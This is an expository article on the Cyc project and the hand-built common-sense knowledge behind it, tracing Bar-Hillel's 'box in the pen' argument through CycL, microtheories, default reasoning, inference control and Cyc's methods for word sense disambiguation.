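# Cyc, Hand-Built Common-Sense Knowledge and Language Models: How Machines Resolve Ambiguity

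## Ambiguous words and the idea behind Cyc

Cyc (pronounced "syke") is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He wanted to give computers common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge that people rarely state because they assume others share it, and the ability to use that knowledge. His staff spent decades entering facts such as "you have to be awake to eat" one by one, in a logical notation that a program could work with.

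Today's chatbots are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. Whatever common sense it has comes from the text it was trained on, rather than from facts entered by hand.

Ambiguous language is a good test of both approaches. Most common words have several meanings, writers seldom say which one they intend, and readers rarely notice that they are choosing. Lenat thought a computer could not make the same choices without common-sense knowledge, and that counting words in text would not replace it.

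### Pens, police and teakettles

Linguists call each meaning of a word a word sense. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the sense that fits a particular context, and programs normally do it by picking from a fixed list of senses. In tests the list usually comes from WordNet, a hand-made database of English that resembles a dictionary but groups words by sense. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) gives the example of the newspaper headline "Drunk Gets 9 Years in Violin Case", which is funny because "case" can mean a court matter or a box for an instrument.

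*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) illustrates ambiguity with simple sentences. "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" use the same words, but a reader takes "pen" to mean an enclosure in the first and a writing tool in the second. In another example, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the pronoun "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same.

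His remaining example comes from translation. Mary pours water into a teakettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. According to Lenat, Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator must use one word for the cold water going into the kettle and another for the hot water coming out. "Water" is ambiguous here only because Japanese makes a distinction that English doesn't, and to choose the right word the translator has to know that a kettle whistles when its water is hot.

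Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions" (collocation is the tendency of certain words to occur together), but that the task "goes from impossible to trivial" for anyone with a little everyday knowledge of the people and objects involved.

The pen sentences show most clearly what he meant. A simple statistical method chooses the sense of "pen" that most often appears with the surrounding words. In both sentences those words are "the", "is", "in", "the" and "box", so a method that ignores their order must choose the same sense twice and get one sentence wrong. Always choosing the more common sense fails in the same way. Someone who knows that a playpen is bigger than a toy box, that a writing pen is smaller than most boxes, and that things fit only inside bigger things can easily understand both sentences.

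Word counts can also strongly favor the wrong word. Lenat imagined a typist who writes that Huck liked to rest his bare toes on the "warm rough wooden sock". "Sock" often occurs near "toes", so the counts favor the typing error. A reader who knows that socks aren't made of wood will guess that the typist meant "dock".

Lenat's remark contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a program cannot resolve these ambiguities unless it has, in some form, knowledge about the things the sentence mentions. The second is that this knowledge cannot come from statistics over text. A program that learned from text alone and resolved such sentences reliably would refute the second claim. The first could still be true, provided that the program had absorbed something about the sizes of pens and boxes and was not exploiting an accidental feature of the test sentences.

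### Bar-Hillel's argument against automatic translation

The sentence about the box and the pen was about 35 years old when Lenat used it. It comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and one of the first people to work on machine translation. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject in June 1952. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. He spent that autumn visiting the American centres to see what they had achieved.

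Bar-Hillel came away convinced that many of them were pursuing an impossible goal, fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's. He argued this in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, and then in a survey for a wider readership, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In the survey, he wrote that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

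His reasons are in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It argues against an idea from *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum that had helped to start the field. Warren Weaver, of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked his readers to imagine looking at a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. They could not tell whether "fast" meant "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole were widened to show N words on either side, the meaning would become clear for a large enough N. Weaver thought the practical question was how small N could be while still giving the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases, and he called for statistical studies to find out.

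Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, the people for whom authors write books, and that Weaver had applied it to computers without noticing the step. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen," and ends with John very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" had only two senses, the writing tool and the enclosure where small children play, and claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to settle on the enclosure. He argued that more context, even a whole book, would not help, because the choice depends on knowing the relative sizes of pens, playpens and toy boxes, and the computer lacks that knowledge. He called the reader's conclusion only almost certain, since the passage might come from a fairy tale or a dream.

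In the same appendix, Bar-Hillel used a second pair of sentences to criticize methods based on a thesaurus, which relates words by topic. When translating into French, such a method would correctly choose *plume*, a writing pen, for "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly choose it for "The inkstand was in the pen" too. Lenat's pair has the same construction, with a box instead of the inkstand, although he does not list Bar-Hillel among his references.

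Colleagues who heard the argument suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel dismissed this as a demand for a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. A machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

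The claim that there are infinitely many facts is the weaker part of this reply, since a finite store of facts and a few rules of arithmetic can produce all the facts about chairs, as Bar-Hillel partly conceded. Choosing the right inference at the right moment is harder, and he pressed that point elsewhere. In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy published "Programs with common sense", an early proposal for programs that reason from everyday facts. According to the discussion reproduced in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), Bar-Hillel objected that the decisive question was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in its memory would pick out the ones it needed as premises. Anyone building the universal encyclopedia would face the same question.

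Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to believe that whole scientific articles contain none. His argument required only that they occur sometimes, because a service promising human-quality translation would then still need a person to check the output. He also thought it dangerous to let a machine choose a word's most frequent translation, since the result would read smoothly and readers would have no warning of its errors. But he did not rule out every kind of machine. Discussing the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could ever translate consistently well, and he expected the group to study them eventually.

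### The founding aim of Cyc

Lenat agreed with Bar-Hillel about what computers lacked, but he took on the job that Bar-Hillel had thought absurd. He began Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. American companies had formed this research consortium in response to Japan's state-backed "Fifth Generation" computer project. At the end of 1994 the work moved to a new company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until his death in 2023.

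Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, started from the expert systems of the day rather than from translation. These programs applied specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. They were brittle, doing well on the problems their builders had foreseen and failing on others. One of the article's examples is a rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, the patient has x. The rule looks sound to a person, who understands at once that it fails if the patient lies, misremembers or misunderstands the question. The program doesn't understand this. Lenat and colleagues pointed out that the program would work the same way if the rule read "if F083(A,B,C) gives D, conclude F002(B,C)".

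Their remedy was to tie every such term to a general model of the world. If the program stores the facts that asking a question is a kind of communication, that communication requires each party to understand the other, and that answering from memory requires accurate memory, it can infer most of the exceptions to the doctor's rule without a programmer listing them. Such a model is called a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that a program can reason over. It is organized around an ontology, the system of concepts and the relations between them, for instance that surgeons are doctors. By 1995 Cyc had roughly 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written facts and rules.

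Lenat and colleagues started with an encyclopedia, but they mostly wanted the knowledge it left out. They described common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They planned to take about 400 very different articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, restate their contents in Cyc's notation, and then write down everything a reader must already know to follow them. Raw encyclopedia text was of little use because no program of the time could extract much from it.

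Ambiguity was one reason for this. An article on water birds called grebes included the fact that grebes have small wings, and the team counted six things this could mean. For example, the wings might be short in absolute terms, short for an aquatic bird, or short compared with the grebe's other parts. In the article, it meant that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than other aquatic birds do. A person understands this without effort and can then enter the fact in the right form. A program reading the article by itself would already need the kind of background knowledge it was reading to acquire.

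Lenat called this a chicken-and-egg relationship, and it explains why he built Cyc by hand. He held that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. Someone who knows about lions can learn about panthers quickly by noting the differences, but a program with an empty knowledge base has nothing to compare them with. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written facts and rules. Once Cyc had this critical mass, it would gather further knowledge by reading text and by machine learning. In 1985 the team had used "critical mass" to mean a knowledge base so large that other researchers would find it less work to build on Cyc than to start afresh. By 1995 the phrase referred to learning, and Lenat expected Cyc to reach that point in the mid-1990s, but it did not. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing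 no alternative but to try".

### The claim about statistics in 1995

Lenat believed there was no alternative because he thought text could teach too little. He argued that textbooks and newspapers leave out obvious facts because readers would find them confusing or insulting. They do not state, for example, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, or that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Cyc was to supply this missing knowledge, which he called the white space in documents.

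This argument has a gap, because text can carry evidence of a fact that no sentence in it states. People may never write that a toy box fits inside a playpen, but they write about toddlers, playpens and the toys inside them in ways that would make no sense if the sizes were different. Whether a program could recover such facts from text was an empirical question, and Lenat's article contains no experiment that bears on it. The methods he named, collocation and frequency, were the ones that other researchers were then using. He did treat the need for Cyc as an open question. On how far a user would get with something simpler that had no common sense, he wrote, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

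In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, a talk from June 1995, Nirenburg (1996) accepted that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable but thought that an incomplete one could still be useful, which is close to the bet Lenat had made. Nirenburg expected the open-endedness of language to eventually defeat statistical methods. But he noted that the best chess programs, which had little knowledge of strategy, consistently beat the ones AI researchers had built on such knowledge, and he allowed that translation might go the same way. The introduction to *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* accepts Bar-Hillel's point that supplying knowledge by hand is impractical, and takes this as a reason to learn from large amounts of naturally occurring text instead.

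Bar-Hillel's sentence remained difficult for a long time. In *The Box is in the Pen*, Jie He and colleagues (2020) built a set of translation tests around ambiguities that take common sense to resolve. The neural translation systems of that time, which learn from text, handled 60.1% of them correctly. Language models have since learned to resolve most ambiguities of this kind, including the one about the police and the demonstrators.

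## How Cyc stores everyday knowledge and reasons with it

Cyc's staff write everyday facts and rules in CycL, a logical language in which each symbol has one fixed meaning. Each fact or rule is called an assertion, and Cyc's inference engine derives new conclusions from the assertions.

### Concepts and the relations between them

CycL has a separate name for each concept. Some names stand for individuals, such as CityOfParisFrance, and others for collections, such as Dog, the collection of all dogs. A playpen and a writing pen have different names, and a lexicon connects the English word "pen" to both.

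Two relations organize the concepts. The relation "isa" places an individual in a collection. The relation "genls" places a smaller collection inside a larger one, so that everything in the smaller belongs to the larger as well. An assertion consists of a relation followed by the things it relates:

```
(isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)
(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)
```

The "isa" assertion comes from *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006), which uses CycL to describe Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in Wittenberg in 1520. The assertion means that the burning was a social gathering. The "genls" assertion comes from Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) and means that every dog is at least partly tangible, so it has mass and takes up space.

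A general rule connects the two relations. If x belongs to collection A, and A lies inside collection B, then x belongs to B:

isa(x, A) and genls(A, B) → isa(x, B)

Because of this rule, the staff can enter a fact once, at the most general level where it holds. Cyc already had assertions that social gatherings are events and that people attend them, so the single line about Luther was enough for Cyc to derive that the burning was an event and had attendees.

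Other assertions limit what a relation can apply to:

```
(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)
(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)
```

In Cyc, argument constraints limit the kinds of things a relation can connect. For example, only an animal can have a biological mother, and the mother must be a female animal. Cyc rejects any assertion that violates a constraint, such as the CycL equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number", an example from Matuszek and colleagues. A program can apply the same check to an ambiguous sentence and discard a reading that puts the wrong kind of thing into a relation.

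Writing assertions takes care, even for simple events. When Matuszek and colleagues described Luther burning the papal document, they had to specify that he destroyed a copy. Otherwise Cyc could have concluded that the work itself no longer existed, as if burning one copy of *Moby Dick* destroyed the novel.

### From frames to logic

In the early years of the project, the team stored knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots, much like a completed form. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, illustrate the format with a frame for George W. Bush whose slot "likesAsFriend" contains Vladimir Putin. Frames suit facts that link one thing to another. Lenat listed five kinds of statement for which they were awkward:

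- relations among three or more things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"
- beliefs and wishes, such as what Israel believes the United States wanted
- general claims, such as "Every married person married someone"
- statements about other statements, for example that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975
- statements tied to a situation, for example that people talking in a car need not make eye contact while one of them is driving

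General claims cause trouble because English sentences of the same form can have different logical structures. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king, but they do not all have the same mother. Logic expresses the difference through the order of "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀), which logicians call quantifiers:

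- King: ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y)). There is one person x who, for every Swede y, is y's king.
- Mother: ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y)). For every Swede y, there is some person x who is y's mother.

If the sentence about mothers had the same structure as the one about the king, it would mean that all Swedes have the same mother. Readers choose the right structure without noticing because they know how families and monarchies work. CycL can express both meanings exactly, but someone translating the English sentence into CycL needs the same knowledge to choose between them.

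By the late 1980s the team had moved to first-order logic, the standard logic for describing individuals and their properties with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". They extended it so that assertions could also be about beliefs, relations and other assertions. A relation in CycL can link any number of things. One assertion in Cycorp's overview links seven things to state that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream. According to the company, Cyc has applied this principle to oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws.

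Cycorp claims that CycL can express anything that people can say in English. Even if that is right, CycL may be unable to express some everyday knowledge, because English itself has limits. Lenat and Marcus doubted that English could fully convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

### Contexts

As the store grew, assertions began to contradict one another. This is a serious problem in ordinary logic, where a program that accepts a contradiction can prove any statement, true or false. If the program accepts both P and not-P, then "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q. Since the program also accepts not-P, it can conclude Q.

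At first Lenat's team kept all assertions in one pool and tried to word each one so that it held everywhere. Later they assigned assertions to microtheories, contexts that each have their own assumptions. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent with one another, but they may contradict assertions elsewhere.

Lenat gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This assertion belongs to a context in which people have normal sight and there is enough light. In the context of total darkness, the assertion "You cannot see anything" holds instead. The two do not conflict, because moving an assertion to another context requires adding any of its original assumptions that the new context lacks. In total darkness, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses". This is still true, but it does not imply that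 you can see anyone's nose in the dark.

Microtheories also save work. The one for normal physical conditions assumes ordinary temperature and pressure, so staff can assert in it that fluorine is a gas without restating those conditions. Others hold the beliefs of particular people or the events of fictional worlds, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and deny that any exist in the real world. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, arranged in a hierarchy in which specific contexts draw on general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, falls under those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world.

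Reasoning across contexts is harder. Suppose P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another. Cyc then needs to work out in which contexts Q is true, and Lenat and Marcus treat this as some of the most important knowledge it needs. Each context is a concept in Cyc's ontology, so CycL can express rules for doing this.

The computer scientist Deniz Yuret doubted that this was enough. In his review of the project, *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996), he pointed out that Lenat had built one large knowledge base to escape the isolation of expert systems, and that dividing it into hundreds of microtheories could bring the isolation back. He also asked how Cyc would know which microtheory to consult for a given question, and found no answer in the published accounts.

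### Default truth and competing arguments

Even within a suitable context, most everyday generalizations have exceptions. The assertion about dogs' legs is an example:

```
(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)
```

The assertion that every dog has four legs is false of some dogs, so Cyc marks it as true by default, meaning that it holds unless there is reason to make an exception. Panton and colleagues list five truth values: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default, and false without exception. Most assertions are true by default or true without exception.

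The team originally gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. Lenat came to regard this as a trap, because nobody knew whether the chance of seeing someone's nose but not their heart was 0.99982 or some other high figure. The numbers also made any two assertions comparable, even if the people who wrote them had never considered them together. Builders of expert systems had adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now uses numbers only where real statistics exist. Elsewhere, the staff can enter a statement that one assertion is less likely than another.

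To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to decide which arguments to prefer. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But in the example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque at home, which is an argument that Fred speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the Basque argument because it is more specific. The Basque argument also overrides a weak argument against it, that few people anywhere speak Basque. When strong arguments remain for and against a statement and no rule favors either side, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

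Without probabilities, Cyc cannot calculate how much confidence falls over a long chain of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37% of the time, and Cycorp reports that Cyc's chains often run to hundreds of steps. Cyc can prefer shorter arguments, as Lenat and Marcus say people do, but this only ranks arguments against each other. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of steps that are each usually true can lead to a false conclusion.

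### One rule in place of a million

Default rules let Cyc cover many cases with few assertions. Lenat's best example concerns occupations, of which Cyc knew about a thousand in 1995. Stating separately that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair would take 1,000 × 999 assertions, or almost a million.

Instead of almost a million assertions, the staff entered about a thousand subtype facts, such as "Surgeons are doctors" and "Masons are builders", and one general rule. The rule is that few people are likely to practice both of two occupations unless one is a subtype of the other. To find out whether a particular surgeon is also a mason, Cyc follows the "genls" links upward from each occupation. Neither search reaches the other occupation, so the rule applies and Cyc concludes that the surgeon is probably not a mason. The rule does not apply to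 surgeon and doctor because a link connects them.

The same method works for living things. Lenat and Marcus consider the 10,000 most common kinds, which form about a hundred million pairs. Cyc's staff entered the standard biological classification and one rule, to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subtype of the other. Cyc can then conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse, although nobody entered any assertion about the two of them.

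This shortcut depends on complete subtype facts, because the rule draws a conclusion from a missing link. If the staff forgot to enter that neurosurgeons are surgeons, Cyc would wrongly conclude that few neurosurgeons practice surgery. Without the rule, it might have left the question open.

### How the inference engine works

Lenat and Marcus demonstrate the basic method with a small scene. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc has the scene in logical form, along with six everyday rules, for example that people love their children and that people smile when something makes them happy. The engine starts by assuming the opposite of what it is trying to establish, that the person is not smiling. It then combines assertions in pairs:

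1. Daughters are children, and people love their children, so people love their daughters.
2. The girl is this person's daughter, so the person loves her.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the person knows that the girl is walking.
4. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
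6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

The last step contradicts the assumption, so the assumption must be false. Each step is logically valid, but Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, since the rules are true only by default. If a user asks why the person is smiling, Cyc can list the steps and the source of each assertion.

The method is general, but it becomes very slow when the engine has to find the six assertions it needs among millions. The engine usually works backward from the question instead. To establish Q, it looks for a rule of the form "P implies Q" and tries to establish P, which may lead to further rules.

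Cyc's logical language adds to the difficulty because, in general, the more such a language can express, the harder it is to reason with. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. Many systems use a simpler language so they can reason faster. A knowledge graph, for example, stores only links between pairs of things, such as the Eiffel Tower and its height. Cycorp kept the more expressive language and looked for other ways to speed up reasoning.

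The team's solution was to store each assertion in more than one way. The staff write it in CycL, and Cyc also converts it into forms that specialized programs can process quickly. For example, a chain of about a dozen "genls" links connects Dog to PartiallyTangible. Cyc calculates in advance every pair of collections that such a chain connects, so the engine can confirm the connection in one step. A similar program handles physical location and can determine at once whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these specialized reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc gives correct answers too slowly in a new field, the staff show its chain of reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoid so many steps, and often build a new reasoner from the reply.

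For each part of a problem, the engine chooses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress. It also sets time limits and abandons work that exceeds them. According to Cycorp, Cyc spends about 90% of its time on the problem itself and 9% on rules for deciding whether to change tactics, such as trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it. The remaining 1% goes to deciding whether to change the whole strategy.

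Cyc kept a general theorem prover, the program that carries out the basic method described above, as a last resort. Lenat wrote in a 2023 footnote that Cyc had called on it for more than a million queries in a row and that it had run out of time on every one. The team had switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Lenat had already written in 1995 that the team "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency". An inference engine is complete if it can eventually find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. Cyc's engine is not complete, so it may find no argument for a statement even when one exists. The theorem prover's record suggests that users lost little when the team switched it off, since a complete method doesn't help them if it never finishes.

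### Finding the right rules

Specialized reasoners make individual steps fast, but the engine still has to choose which steps to try, the problem Bar-Hillel raised in 1959. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016), by Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, two of whom worked at Cycorp, describes how this problem arises in Cyc, which by then contained 21.7 million assertions.

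In one example, a user asks what kinds of event happen as part of a birthday party. Under one of Cyc's physics rules, when something absorbs a photon, a particle of light, its energy changes as part of the same event. Since the rule concerns events within events, the engine could apply it to the question and start reasoning about whether birthday parties involve photons. The argument constraints do not prevent this, because the rule requires only some kind of situation, and a birthday party is one.

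To speed up inference, Sharma and colleagues collected cases in which each rule had worked and extracted a description of the things involved. From 1,900 successful uses of a rule about location, the program learned that the rule applies to cities, regions and the facilities in them, so the engine will try that rule late when the question is about a plant cell. They also trained a statistical model to predict whether the engine would solve a subproblem, using features such as the number of unknowns. In experiments on thousands of queries, the two methods cut inference time by about a factor of ten.

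Cycorp researchers later tested other ways to guide the search. *Identifying Useful Inference Paths in Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases by Retrograde Analysis* describes a database of reasoning paths that have led to successful proofs. In *Simulation-Based Approach to Efficient Commonsense Reasoning in Very Large Knowledge Bases*, Sharma and Goolsbey (2019) used random simulation to choose the next step and reported faster and better answers on hundreds of queries. Cyc thus relied partly on statistics to decide when to use the knowledge that Lenat's staff had written by hand.

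Outside users ran into the engine's limits early. *Regularity Document Generation and Cyc* (1995) describes a group that wanted to use Cyc to generate explanatory and argumentative texts, but found that the shortcuts its designers had taken for speed made it unsuited to the deep chains of logic such texts need. In *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007), Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran described problems they had using ResearchCyc, an edition for researchers, to process web queries. Their longer study, *Usability of upper level ontologies* (2010), examined how easily people could use ResearchCyc. The hierarchy of microtheories is one obstacle for newcomers, who may have to find out which of thousands of contexts contains or inherits a fact before asking about it.

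Outsiders have had little opportunity to study the engine. Cycorp's online glossary briefly describes what it does, and the company reserves some of the training material for employees. Most published figures for the engine's speed and the length of its arguments come from Cycorp. Lenat introduced his footnote about the theorem prover as "something we don't often talk about". For the ten years before the footnote appeared, anyone relying on older descriptions of Cyc would have wrongly believed that the theorem prover was still running.

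## How Cyc chooses between the senses of a word

Every name in CycL has one fixed meaning, but an English word may correspond to several names. Before Cyc can apply its assertions to a sentence, it has to find the concept the writer meant by each word. It starts with a list of candidates and then looks for reasons to reject or favor each one.

### The lexicon

The candidates come from the lexicon, the part of the knowledge base that connects English words to concepts. The simplest connection is an assertion with the relation "denotation". Cox (2005), in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, quotes one for "bat" from ResearchCyc:

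```
(denotation Bat-TheWord SimpleNoun 0 Bat-Mammal)
```

Bat-TheWord stands for the English word. The next item gives the part of speech, and the number distinguishes senses with the same part of speech. Two more assertions link the noun to a baseball bat, as sense 1, and the verb to the act of batting. In "He spotted the bat", the grammar shows that "bat" is a noun, so it could mean the animal or the baseball bat. Cyc treats the noun as ambiguous only because two noun links exist. If the staff had entered only the animal, Cyc would take the noun to mean the animal even in baseball reports.

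Verbs need more than a link, because a verb also connects the other words in its sentence. For "eat" with an object, Panton and colleagues give a template with marked places for the subject and the object. A program that finds "eat" in a sentence fills in these places to produce a statement that an eating event took place, that the subject performed it and that the object was consumed. A second entry, for "eat" without an object, leaves out the statement about the object. Some nouns also have templates. The one for "bachelor" states that the person is a single adult male.

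In 2006, the lexicon had entries for more than 20,000 single-word forms, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 proper names. Its builders, Burns and Davis, explain in *Building and Maintaining a Semantically Adequate Lexicon Using Cyc* that they wanted a practical tool for Cyc's applications and were not trying to test a linguistic theory.

The lexicon is much less complete than a dictionary, because Cycorp's staff created concepts to support reasoning, not to cover English. Some concepts have no English word. TemporalStuffType, for example, is the collection of all kinds whose members belong to the kind at every moment they exist. Animals are one such kind, since an animal is an animal for as long as it exists. Many rare or technical senses of English words have no concept in Cyc. WordNet divides words into much finer senses, so scores from tests that use WordNet are not directly comparable with Cyc's.

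Several early Cycorp applications avoided the problem by asking the user. If someone typed "turkey", the program asked whether they meant the bird, the meat or the country. That works in a conversation, but a program that reads documents by itself has nobody to ask.

### Ruling out impossible readings

Argument constraints, which limit what can fill each slot of a relation, let Cyc discard some readings automatically. Cycorp's standard example is "Gates founded Microsoft". One of its parsers, the programs that turn English into CycL, used thousands of hand-written patterns. The pattern for founding consists of a noun phrase, the word "founded" and another noun phrase, together with a CycL formula that has two blanks. The lexicon links "Gates" both to Bill Gates and to the kind of gate found in a fence, so the parser produces two readings:

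```
(foundingAgent MicrosoftInc BillGates)

(thereExists ?X
   (and (isa ?X Gate)
        (foundingAgent MicrosoftInc ?X)))
```

The second reading means that some gate founded Microsoft. English grammar allows it, since a plural noun can begin such a sentence, as in "Landowners founded this country". But the founder's slot accepts only an agent, something that can act, such as a person. A gate is not an agent, so Cyc rejects the reading.

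This single constraint excludes every object that cannot act, including ones the staff never thought of in connection with companies. The method fails when all the candidates satisfy the constraint. For example, a person can spot an animal as easily as a club, so the constraints leave "He spotted the bat" ambiguous.

Other hand-built ontologies support the same method. In *Searching Semantic Resources for Complex Selectional Restrictions to Support Verb Sense Disambiguation*, Taylor, Carlson and colleagues used one called SUMO to separate the sense of "meet" in which physical things converge from the sense in which people or organizations meet. The first sense requires a subject and an object that are physical but are not thinking agents. Finding the right categories by hand was too slow for a large vocabulary, so they wrote a program that proposed such restrictions from sentences with labeled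 senses. On those same sentences, the program's restrictions produced fewer errors than the hand-written ones, though a fair comparison would need new sentences.

Cycorp's later parser made the checks more detailed. *Semantic Construction Grammar* (Schneider and Witbrock 2021, first presented in 2015) describes patterns whose blanks each accept only one type of concept. For example, the pattern "big" plus a physical thing would match "big building". After a pattern matches, Cyc runs further tests on the meaning.

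Some tests belong to a particular pattern. "Blow out" describes a different kind of event for a candle, a tire and a window. The pattern for an action and its object therefore tests whether the object can undergo each kind of event, which leaves only the appropriate sense for a candle. Other tests block a reading. A pattern that correctly interprets "intracellular accumulation" as movement inside cells would also interpret "electron transport" as transport into electrons, so the staff can add an exception for subatomic particles. Schneider and Witbrock acknowledged that the pattern would need many more exceptions and hoped that machine learning would supply them.

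Cyc also checks each reading against its general knowledge. For example, it rejects the riverbank sense of "bank" in "a bank is a kind of company" because its knowledge base includes the fact that nothing is both a riverbank and a company.

"The song has 6 notes" is harder. A note can be a musical sound or a written message. The relation for counting parts accepts both tangible and intangible things, because both cars and songs have parts. Checking each slot separately therefore allows a song made of six written messages. Schneider and Witbrock solve this with a constraint between the slots, which requires an intangible whole to have intangible parts. A song is intangible and written messages are tangible, so Cyc can reject that reading.

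These checks can eliminate many combinations. For example, in "G12V-K-Ras", the name of a mutated protein, Cyc has six candidates for "G", including the gram and the amino acid glycine, and four for "V", including the volt, the amino acid valine and a television miniseries. With one candidate each for "12" and "K-Ras", that makes 24 combinations. Only one fits a pattern and passes the tests, and it means that valine has replaced glycine at position 12 of the K-Ras protein.

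Such a search can be slow, because a pattern may contain any of the more general concepts that a candidate falls under, and most concepts in Cyc fall under 40 to 120. Even at 40 each, the 24 combinations grow to about 61 million possible patterns. (Schneider and Witbrock give about 6.1 million, but the factors they list multiply to ten times that.) Their program first looks for patterns with matching fixed words or symbols, here only the hyphen, and expands the concepts only for the patterns that remain.

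The parser keeps every reading of a sentence that passes all the tests. If more than one passes, something other than the parser has to choose between them.

### Weighing the readings that remain

Cycorp's TextLearner, a program from the mid-2000s for acquiring knowledge by reading, could favor one reading of an ambiguous word over the others. If a document mentioned "Washington", for example, TextLearner would record three hypotheses about what the word meant there: the state, the District of Columbia or the first US president. It put each hypothesis in its own microtheory, so that Cyc could work out what followed from each reading separately. It could also delay the choice, since evidence in a later paragraph might favor a different reading.

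Some of the evidence comes from closeness in the ontology. An article that mentions a teacher and a principal probably uses "coach" for a person, not a class of travel. TextLearner detects this by looking for specific collections that two candidates share. In this case, teachers, principals and coaches all appear in the collection of occupations. Sharing a very general collection is no evidence, because almost any two things do, so Cyc has relations that pick out only the nearest collections. For example, Bill Gates belongs to both ComputerScientist and Person, but Person does not count as a nearest collection because ComputerScientist lies inside it.

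Closeness can also come from other assertions. Cyc contains an assertion that fire trucks are typically red:

```
(colorOfType FireTruck RedColor)
```

The relation "colorOfType" is a special case of the broader relation "conceptuallyRelated", so Cyc can infer that the concept of a fire truck is related to the color red. This relation has a direction. A mention of a fire truck makes a mention of red more likely, but red things are so common that a mention of red hardly makes a mention of a fire truck more likely. TextLearner also considers distance, so "fire truck" counts more strongly toward the color sense of "red" in "The red fire truck sounded its horn" than when the two terms are in neighboring sentences.

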